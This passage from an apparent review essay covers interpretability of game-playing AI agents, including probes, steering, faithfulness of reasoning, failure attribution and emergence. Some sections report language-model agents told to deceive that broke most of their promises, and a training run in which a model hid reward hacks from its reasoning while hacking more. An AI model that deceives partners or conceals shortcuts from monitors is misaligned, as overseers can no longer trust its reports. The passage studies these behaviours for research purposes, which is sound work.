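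A feature's name does little to fill this gap. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma where "green" meant cooperate and "blue" meant defect. The average probability of defection was 69 per cent when a feature for "sacrifice" was subtracted and 22 per cent when it was added. Someone might conclude from the feature's name that the model cooperates because it is willing to make sacrifices.

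But features for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects, presumably by making one answer more likely. Subtracting a feature for "environment" substantially increased defection, while a feature for "trust", which seems far more relevant, only reduced it from 50 to 47 per cent. Chojnacki tested 2,339 features in this model, so some with relevant names could easily be among the most effective by chance.

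Sun and Zhang found another way for names to mislead. When they steered their model towards forgiveness, its answers were rated more forgiving by another language model, but its choices in several games became less forgiving. In the Trust Game, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. Someone who read only its justifications would have thought the steering had worked as intended.

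Removing a direction is a better test of whether a model relies on it, as with Llama's addition. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) did this during whole games, so each altered move became part of the history for the next.

They had first noticed that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model usually alternated between its two actions from round to round, even in a game where one action was always better. Often both players chose the same action and then both switched to the other, over and over. Tit-for-tat doesn't explain this, because two tit-for-tat players who chose the same action would keep repeating it. When the players exchanged a short message before each round, most of the switching stopped.

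Lorè and colleagues compared activations after messages about mutual benefit with activations after self-interested messages. They removed the resulting direction in layer 22 while two copies of the model played the Prisoner's Dilemma with messages. Switching rose from 6 to 70 per cent of rounds. The model still chose confidently, so the removal had not just made it act randomly. However, they did not remove random directions for comparison, and they acknowledge that removing other directions might have a similar effect.

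### An estimate of the partner, poorly used

The explanation "it infers its partner's strategy and plays the best reply" implies that the model has an estimate of its partner's strategy. None of these experiments looked for such an estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for one in models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. In the paper's simplest games, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, and the model saw the payoffs and all past moves.

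Linear probes could recover the opponent's move probabilities from the model's activations, usually more accurately than the model could report them when asked. But the model may be inferring little. A probe of the same kind given only the information in the prompt did almost as well, because counting the opponent's past moves gives a close estimate of those probabilities.

The second half of the description, "plays the best reply", is less accurate than the first and describes these models poorly. In about 95 per cent of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The estimate does have some influence on the action. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the activations towards a different opponent, the model's choices moved closer to those it made against such an opponent in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected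 by chance.

In another test, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. The larger models chose the best reply more often than in the easier versions, although probes could barely recover the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may choose an action directly from past moves and payoffs, without identifying the type.

### Partner models in agents trained by reinforcement learning

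These language models learned mostly from text, but a smaller line of work looks for partner models in networks that learned by acting alongside other agents. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), researchers at the University of Tartu trained agents together to spread out over different spots. A linear decoder could read the other agents' final destinations from each agent's hidden layers. But the agents had developed preferences for particular spots, so some of the decoder's accuracy may have come from these habits.

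*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) gives the most relevant evidence. The researchers trained agents to make soup in the cooking game Overcooked with partners that were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving. Each agent could decide which task its partner worked on but was not told the partner's speeds. Its network carried 128 numbers from step to step, as many as the networks of Weis and colleagues.

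Probes on these numbers did no better than chance at the start of a game but improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent's memory came to resemble its memory in games played entirely with the second kind of partner.

The probes did much worse for agents that had trained without any control over their partner's task. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent develops a model of its partner when it can use that model to influence what the partner does. This is plausible, but the probes might also have picked up something simpler, the agent's memory of its own orders. An agent that assigns tasks well gives each partner the task it is faster at, so those orders would reveal a good deal about the partner's speeds.

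The researchers did not test whether changing the agents' memory changed their orders. They suggest starting an agent with the memory from an earlier game to see if it adapts faster to the same partner. Giving it the memory from a game with the opposite kind of partner would be closer to an interchange intervention. If the memory contains a partner model that the agent uses, the agent should then begin by assigning the wrong task.

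## Do the agents' written reasoning and logs supply the missing steps?

Researchers could examine only the moves and activations of the soup-making agents. A language-model agent usually also writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought before it acts, and teams of such agents exchange messages that a program can log. The reasoning might read, "The opponent copied my last two moves, so it is probably playing tit-for-tat, and I should cooperate." Such reasoning looks like the step-by-step trace that other neural policies lack.

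An agent's written reasoning deserves some weight because a language model reads its own text as it goes, so a sentence about the opponent can affect everything the model writes afterwards. But every word also results from calculations in dozens of layers, and whatever decides the action may never appear in the text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. Among the cases in which the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

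Two November 2026 studies from Columbia University examine written reasoning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a belief about the opponent should matter.

### A belief after every sentence

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play 250 games, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one plays tit-for-tat. The fifth, grim trigger, cooperates until the model defects, then defects in every later round. The prompt gave the usual payoffs, the last ten rounds, and a 70 per cent chance of another round. It didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy, but it called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", words that strongly influenced other models.

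The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence they cut the text off and asked a multiple-choice question, either which of the five types the opponent was or which action the model would take. They read the probability of each option from the model's last layer instead of having it write an answer, which gave them one curve for its belief about the opponent's type and one for its action.

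In round 14 of a game against the constant cooperator, the model's first ten sentences repeated the prompt. The probability of the right opponent rose when the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. That probability then fluctuated through several sentences that began with "Wait", and settled around the 34th sentence. Within about five more sentences, the probability of defecting, which is the best reply, also jumped.

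The table compares the readouts before the first sentence and after the last one, averaged over all the games.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before | After | Probability of best action, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

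Reasoning made the best action much more likely against four of the opponents, so the text, or at least the extra computation from writing it, affects the decision. This is weaker evidence that the model identifies its opponent's strategy and then picks the best reply. Defecting is best against the first three opponents, and against grim trigger once triggered. A model that became more inclined to defect as it wrote would improve in much the same way against these four, and would also do worse against tit-for-tat, as this model did.

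The tit-for-tat games provide better evidence for a link between belief and action. The model tended to cooperate in rounds where it ended up correctly identifying tit-for-tat, and to defect in rounds where it mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector.

### Does the belief come first?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether earlier changes in one curve helped predict later changes in the other. Changes in belief predicted changes in action better than the reverse, for every opponent and every delay they tried. The belief typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against the constant defector and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat, while the action settled only at about 98 per cent.

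The belief tends to come before the action, but that doesn't establish that it causes the action. The prompt asked the model to think about "what your opponent is likely to do" and then about which action served its interest, so the order may partly come from the instructions. The question about the opponent could also create the belief it is meant to measure, because a model that had not considered the opponent's type might work it out from the history when offered five options. The researchers describe the belief as guiding the decision, not as its only cause, and leave interventions on it to future work.

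Their sentence ablation comes closer to an intervention. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest of the text, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later word changed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the probabilities of the next word $w$ with and without the sentence. It is zero if the deletion makes no difference. Deleting a sentence usually affects its neighbours most, so the researchers compared each pair of sentences with other pairs the same distance apart. They counted a later sentence as dependent on an earlier one if the effect was at least eight times the average for that distance.

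Most of the reasoning had three main parts: reviewing the history, settling on a type of opponent, and calculating payoffs. Against the two constant opponents, about 31 per cent of the sentences were about identifying the opponent. Against more ambiguous opponents, this share fell by half, and late in the game about half of the text was backtracking and reciting past rounds.

The ablation shows which sentences the model draws on when it predicts the rest of its text. But it leaves the later sentences unchanged, so it does not show what the model would have written, or how it would have played, without the deleted sentence. A sentence could strongly affect the wording of the next paragraph but barely affect the move.

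### Losing the right answer

Almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds ended with a wrong identification. In 94.6 per cent of those, the right answer had appeared earlier in the reasoning. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed close to 1 from about the 50th sentence to the 67th, where the model revisited one of its own earlier defections. By the 75th sentence, its reasoning had led it to drop the correct belief, and the probability of defecting had started to rise.

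The percentage may overstate how close the model came to success. The belief curve can swing widely from sentence to sentence, so the right answer may often have come up only briefly. A useful comparison would be how often the curve also passes through "tit-for-tat" when the opponent chooses at random.

The researchers point out that some of the wrong identifications were not reasoning mistakes. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looks the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, is a triggered grim player or always defects. Because the model also defected in those rounds, the history has no evidence that would distinguish them.

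The model could still find out by cooperating once. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, defecting forever from here is worth 3.33 points on average against any of the three. Cooperating once loses 1 point if the opponent keeps defecting. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it starts cooperating again, and continued cooperation is worth 7 points in total. The trial is worthwhile whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1/4.67, or about 21 per cent. The model became more confident as the games went on, whether or not it was right, and rarely reconsidered a belief once it had settled on one. The written reasoning helped the researchers here because it showed that the model had considered the right explanation and dropped it, whereas a table of moves would have shown only that it defected too much.

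### What the middle layers held

The readouts so far all come from the last layer. To look for ideas that never reached the text, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that first translates a middle layer's activations with a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The matrix records how small changes in the middle layer affect the last layer on average. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later.

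In one tit-for-tat game, the model first wrote "exploit" 605 word fragments after "exploit" and related words appeared on these lists. The researchers then collected the top 20 candidates at every position in all 250 games and grouped the common ones into families. The table gives the share of rounds in which each family appeared on the lists but never in the text.

| Words in the family | On the lists but not in the text |
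|---|---|
| selfish, vulnerable, sucker, naive | 96.9% |
| exploit and its forms | 73.9% |
| punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| unlikely, inconsistent, confused, stuck | 47.4% |
| betray, gamble, risk, tricky | 46.8% |
| mirror, tit, tat, mutual, forgive | 2.4% |

The model therefore often wrote about reciprocity but seldom used words about being a victim. The researchers lean towards reading this as a hidden fear of exploitation. A simpler possibility is that the model expressed the same ideas in other words. For example, "It might take advantage of me" contains no words from the first two families. Also, with 20 candidates at every position, a word has many chances to appear among them at least once.

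The lists vary with the opponent, which suggests they contain more than noise. Words about exploitation appeared in 14 per cent of reasoning segments against the constant defector, compared with 23 per cent against the constant cooperator and 25 per cent against the random player. But the text also varied with the opponent, so the lists may partly reflect the text. Nobody has yet removed these directions from the activations to see whether the model plays differently, so it is unclear whether the decision depended on them.

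### Promises and private plans

A model told to mislead should be a harder case. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the same three researchers had copies of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model play each other and exchange a one-sentence message in each round. They told some agents to be benevolent, told others to mislead their opponents for their own benefit, and gave a third group neither instruction. Random noise reversed a tenth of all actions, so an agent could always blame a defection on the noise.

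The deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, the neutral agents about 1 per cent, and the benevolent agents none. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also calculated how much an agent's message reduced uncertainty about its next action. The reduction was about half a bit for benevolent and neutral agents and 0.02 bits for deceptive ones. A full bit would settle an even choice between two actions. Part of this gap may exist because the deceptive agents defected most of the time, which left little uncertainty for a message to reduce.

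So someone reading the log would learn little from the deceptive agents' messages. The agents' private reasoning, which the opponent never saw, should reveal more. The researchers compared rounds in which a deceptive agent planned to defect with rounds in which it meant to cooperate but the noise reversed its move. They trained one classifier on the words and word pairs in the private reasoning, and another, a linear probe, on activations two thirds of the way through the network.

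They scored both by AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The text classifier scored 0.50 and the probe 1.00. A classifier given facts from the prompt, such as both players' past defections, scored 0.76.

The plan to betray appears perfectly clear in the activations and invisible in the reasoning, but the noise had reversed an intention to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds compared. The researchers rightly say that this imbalance does not bias the AUC, but it does make the AUC uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.36 to 0.65 for the text classifier. That classifier only counts words and had about 20 examples of the rarer kind to learn from at a time, so it could easily miss a plan that a human reader would notice.

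The probe reads the activations at the point where the agent declares its action, so it may be detecting only the word "Cooperate" or "Defect" that the agent is about to write. All the rounds in the comparison contain a promise to cooperate, so "plans to defect" and "plans to deceive" pick out the same rounds. Researchers could separate the two by applying the probe to neutral agents that decide to defect without having promised anything. If it responded in the same way, it would be detecting upcoming defection, not deceit specifically. Applying the probe earlier in the reasoning would show whether the plan existed before the agent was about to announce its action.

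### Pressure on the text

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalized reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

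In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty itself probably caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Whether a chain of thought is faithful therefore depends on the training, and the results of testing one model's reasoning may not hold for the next version.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

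When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, engineers often want to know which agent went wrong and when, a more modest question than how an agent reached its decision. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this failure attribution. They assembled Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

Their definition is an interventionist one. Let $\tau$ be the record of a failed run and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$, with the later steps adjusted to match. If $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the step to find is

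$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)}\ t \quad \text{such that} \quad Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and }\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

This is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose a search agent reports a wrong price at step 3, a second agent uses it in a calculation at step 5, and a third approves the result at step 7 without checking it. Correcting either step 3 or step 7 might have led to the right answer. Step 3 fits the definition because it came first, although an engineer who can't make the search agent more reliable might care more about the missing check.

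Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, not by rerunning the systems with a step corrected. The labelling took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels before they discussed them. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o in three ways. The figures below are averages over short and long logs, with and without the right answer to the original task.

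| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving of the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Different methods score best at identifying the agent and the step, and the best step score is only slightly better than guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no faulty steps.

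Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same benchmark. The models named the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. Models also still name the right agent more often than the right step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 per cent of the long logs but the right step in 36 per cent, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a marked gap between agent and step accuracy for every method it compares.

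Zheng and colleagues also examined the activations of smaller models reading the logs. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in 11 per cent of the short logs when given the whole log at once, while a linear probe on its activations found the step in 48 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model "knows but won't say". This may overstate what the model knows, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the model was not. The probe could have learned, for instance, that decisive mistakes tend to occur early.

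Their second experiment is more persuasive. They found attention heads that tended to focus on the faulty step, took a vote among them, and added the winning step's number to the signal of heads that influence the answer. This raised the same model's accuracy on the short logs to 30 per cent. They used labelled failures to help choose the heads, but the vote in each new case came from the model's own attention.

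### When the answer is in the position or the wording

A system can also identify the right step without analyzing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing every method with rules that ignore the content and always pick the first, middle or last step. If most faults in a benchmark occur at the end, the "always last" rule will score well.

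Researchers can get more reliable labels by creating failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs that began as successes. Its designers inserted an error at one step and kept the run only if the outcome changed to failure, so they know from an intervention that the step mattered. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that cues in these runs can reveal the inserted error. On another benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, which are the ones engineers have to deal with.

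With natural failures, the labels depend on human judgement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gave its three annotators complete execution traces and finalised a label only when all three agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as information, on the grounds that the failure itself can be ambiguous. This seems right for cases like the wrong price, where a single label hides the fact that two different repairs would have worked.

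Even a perfect account of which agent failed, and at which step, would trace the team's behavior but not the computation inside any agent's network. An engineer who learns that the search agent misread a page at step 12 knows where to look. Explaining why it misread the page requires examining its activations, which the log does not contain.

### What the law means by traceability

The European Union's AI Act uses "traceability" in the engineers' sense. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems. A provider could comply by keeping a good log, without knowing what the network's parts do. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

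Recording every step of a decision is different from explaining it. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. EU data protection law lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough alone, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The customer was entitled to learn which personal data the system had used and how.

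The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation can be true and useful without describing the mechanism. Networks A and B respond identically to every change in their partner's moves, so the same such explanation would be correct for both.

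## Does explaining each agent explain the group?

Engineers can trace a failure through a team's log without understanding any of the team's agents. It is less obvious whether someone who completely understood every agent would also understand the group. Two tit-for-tat players are a good test case because five known numbers fully specify each player's policy.

### Two readable players who make mistakes

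As we saw, one mistaken defection makes the two players take turns defecting and lowers their average from 3 points per round to 2.5. Now suppose that in every round each player has probability $\varepsilon$ of making the opposite of its intended move, independently of the other player. In a long game their average falls to 2.25, whether $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand or one in three.

To derive this, we treat the pair as a single system with four states, the joint outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. After CC, both players intend to cooperate, so the next outcome is CC if neither slips, CD or DC if one does, and DD if both do. After CD, the first player intends to defect and the second to cooperate, so DC is the outcome if neither slips. With this round's outcome in the rows and the next round's in the columns, the probabilities are

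$$M=\begin{pmatrix} a&b&b&c\\ b&c&a&b\\ b&a&c&b\\ c&b&b&a\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=(1-\varepsilon)^2,\quad b=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon),\quad c=\varepsilon^2$$

Every row has to sum to 1, because something must happen next. Here every column also contains $a$, $b$, $b$ and $c$, so the columns sum to 1 as well, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. If the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, the chance of each in the next round is a quarter of its column's sum, which is again a quarter. When $\varepsilon$ is strictly between 0 and 1, every entry is positive, and a standard theorem then guarantees that the pair approaches these equal frequencies from any starting point. The long-run average is therefore

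$$\frac{3+0+5+1}{4}=2.25$$

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s* (Glynatsi, 2017) simulated matches at different noise levels and found that two tit-for-tat players scored no better than tit-for-tat does against a random player. Rare mistakes take time to have their full effect. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the players still average about 2.62 points per round over the first 100 rounds.

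We can calculate the 2.25 from both players' rules and the error rate, but not from either rule alone. With rare mistakes, the same tit-for-tat player earns about 3 per round against someone who always cooperates and about 1 against someone who always defects. The method for calculating the 2.25 works for any two memory-one players, and *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives the general matrix.

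### When the only way to find out is to run it

Philosophers have a stricter standard for calling a group's behaviour more than the sum of its parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows wildly before settling down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to simulate every step.

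By this standard the 2.25 is not weakly emergent, because we can derive it with a little algebra instead of running the simulation. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls properties that we can predict from the components this way "resultant". So a group's result can surprise people who know every member's rule without being emergent in Bedau's sense.

Nobody has such a shortcut for two of the networks that Weis and colleagues trained, so the practical way to find out how they will play each other is to let them play. Their joint behaviour may still not be weakly emergent, because Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, and there may be one that nobody has found. A good account of each network might provide it. For example, if both networks play tit-for-tat with occasional mistakes, the algebra above applies to them too.

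*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that weak emergence concerns only what we can know. Bedau (2008) replies in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* that it is an objective feature of the way many small causes combine. On Bedau's account, even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps, only faster. Both sides can agree that in such systems, someone who knows every part's rule must still work through the interactions to know the outcome.

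### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Some social scientists hold that explaining a group requires running its parts together. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, gives the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, explaining a pattern in a society requires showing how agents following local rules could produce it. Proving that the pattern is an equilibrium may explain why it persists, but not how the agents reached it. This objection applies well to the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation between tit-for-tat players can be an equilibrium, yet most of McAvoy and colleagues' simulated learners ended up defecting.

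A simulation can be informative even when it fails to reproduce a pattern. Epstein describes a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until they vanished from it around 1300. Simulated households that responded only to the environment declined steeply at about the right time but did not disappear. This suggests that something else, perhaps social institutions, contributed to the real departure.

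Success is harder to interpret because different rules can generate the same pattern. A simulation of two players who toss coins would match the noisy tit-for-tat pair, producing all four outcomes equally often and averaging 2.25, although neither simulated player responds to the other. Epstein accepts that generating a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for explaining it. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes searching automatically for many sets of rules that generate a given pattern, then using further evidence to choose among them.

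Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, object that producing a pattern in a simulation proves only that the pattern is possible. They discuss a simulation of the Marseille fish market that reproduced buyers' loyalty to particular sellers. Its designers varied only one condition, so it gave little insight into what the loyalty depended on. Marchionni and Ylikoski think an explanation requires systematically changing the assumptions and seeing how the outcome changes.

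We can do this for the tit-for-tat pair. Let $q$ be the probability that a player cooperates after its partner defects. The player defects after its partner cooperates only by mistake, with probability $\varepsilon$. In the long run, the share $s$ of moves that are cooperative has to satisfy

$$s = (1-\varepsilon)s + q(1-s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{q}{q+\varepsilon}$$

A strict tit-for-tat player cooperates after a defection only by mistake, so $q=\varepsilon$ and the cooperation rate $s$ is one half at any noise level. If each player instead intends to overlook one defection in ten, and one move in a hundred goes wrong, $q$ is 0.108. Cooperation then rises to about 92 per cent and the average payoff to about 2.91, an improvement that the coin-tossing simulation would not have indicated. This result agrees with Molander's finding that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage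 from noise.

### Populations that learn

Evolutionary game theory has a standard way to describe how a whole population changes, the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff of everyone, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Strategies that do better than average spread, and the others shrink. Suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat players, with share $x$, and constant defectors, and that each game continues after every round with probability 0.75. If nobody makes mistakes, the expected totals calculated earlier put tit-for-tat ahead of defection by $5x-1$ points per game, so the equation becomes

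$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(5x-1)$$

Tit-for-tat dies out if it starts below one fifth of the population and takes over if it starts above that. One fifth was also the threshold at which a single rational agent should start to cooperate, but here it is a share of the population, and the agents don't need any beliefs.

The replicator equation can also describe a single learner if $x_i$ is the probability that the learner takes action $i$. Predictive policy improvement, the planning method of Weis and colleagues, multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\beta\hat Q)$ and rescales. For small $\beta$, this changes each probability by about $\beta x_i(\hat Q_i-\bar Q)$, where $\bar Q$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the learner's action probabilities, so it is approximately a small step of the replicator equation. Because the equation contains no network parameters, it applies even though every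 phase of training starts with a new network, to the extent that this network learns the adjusted probabilities.

The replicator equation also shows why the 2.25 matters for a population. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) uses the same kind of joint chain to calculate the long-run payoff between any two strategies, and these payoffs can be put into the equation. In long games with 1 per cent noise, an unconditional cooperator earns about 2.96 against tit-for-tat players, who earn 2.25 against one another, so unconditional cooperation spreads. Constant defectors can then invade, because they earn about 4.94 against the cooperators. Once defectors dominate, a small group of tit-for-tat players can grow again, because they earn 2.25 with one another while defectors earn about 1. The population can therefore cycle among the three strategies even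 though no single player's rule involves a cycle, and someone can predict this without examining how any player computes its moves.

The equation assumes a very large population in which any member may meet any other. In a small population, chance alone can eliminate a successful strategy. The equation also cannot introduce a new strategy, because a share of zero stays at zero. Weis and colleagues' agents, however, learned extortion even though no one had put it into the population.

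A more basic problem is that neural networks generalise. Networks A and B, from the interchange tests, both cooperate unless the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. Suppose both networks are still learning, but only the weights from their hidden units to the output can change. Training now rewards them for defecting when the partner cooperated in the round before last and then defected. In both networks, only the first hidden unit is active after that history, so training lowers its weight. Once the weight falls below 0.5, A still cooperates with a partner that cooperated in both rounds, because both of its hidden units are then active. But B has the same hidden values after either history, so it now also defects against a partner that has always cooperated.

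The two agents started with the same policy and received the same training, but ended up with different policies. An equation that contains only strategies and payoffs can't predict this difference. To predict what a group of such agents will learn next, we need to know something about how each network represents its situation.

### When does a message mean something?

Agents trained together can also learn to send each other messages whose meanings nobody assigned. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed that decoding a message by checking what its sender does next can be misleading. They distinguished positive signaling, in which messages are related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages affect the receiver.

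The agents played one-round games with new random payoffs each time and could exchange messages before acting. In games with two actions each, the messages carried information about the sender's next action, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 means none. The researchers then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before it reached the receiver. The score was still 0.20, so the benefit of signaling could not explain why the agents' messages carried this information.

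The messages varied with the actions as a side effect of the networks' design. Each network computed both from the same hidden layer, which training had organised by action. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for messages, the score fell to 0.03. Changing a message had almost no effect on the receiving agent's choice in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games. The messages also added little to what the receiver could work out from the payoffs.

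The honest messages of the language-model agents described earlier carried about half a bit of information about the sender's next action. This figure also measures signaling, so it cannot show whether the messages influenced the opponents. Blocking the messages is not a reliable test either, because Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may do worse simply because silence is unlike anything in its training. They recommend replacing one message with another and measuring the effect on the receiver's action.

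Later papers disagree about what should count as listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) considers positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses a looser definition, under which a receiver has listened even if it processes a message and then disregards it. Behavioural experiments are enough to detect listening as Lowe and colleagues define it, but not as the survey does, because a message that the receiver considered and rejected may not change its action. Only the receiver's activations could distinguish such a message from one it ignored. Poupart and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, using causal interventions to find out how agents derive meaning from learned messages.

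### Where a failure began

Failures can spread between agents even without messages, because each agent responds to what the others do. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) concludes that blame should account for how an action's effects pass through other agents' responses. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), Shefin, Gupta and colleagues try to identify "Patient-0", the agent where a failure started. This is hard because the first agent to show signs of trouble may just be the most sensitive.

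Their method has two stages. The first takes the action an agent currently prefers and defines a cost $J$ that rises as the agent becomes less likely to choose it. It then changes the agent's observation $o$ by a small amount $\eta$ and measures how far the cost departs from a straight-line prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}=J(o+\eta)-\big(J(o)+\nabla J(o)^{\top}\eta\big)$$

A large value means a small change in the agent's observations could sharply change its actions. The first agent whose value leaves its normal range becomes the suspect.

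The second stage uses a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state of the game and everyone's actions. The researchers use the critic's derivatives to estimate which other agents' actions affected the suspect most and whether the effect was growing or shrinking. They follow the strongest growing influence backwards until they find no earlier source. In one five-agent episode, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 crossed the threshold first, at step 7. The second stage correctly identified agent 3 as the source.

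They tested two training algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO, in a game where agents spread out over landmarks and in a StarCraft II battle with three soldiers. In each episode they made one agent take its worst actions.

| Game | Training | Right after stage 1 | Right after stage 2 | Misleading first alarms corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% | 66.9% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% | 66.7% |
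| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% | 40.1% |
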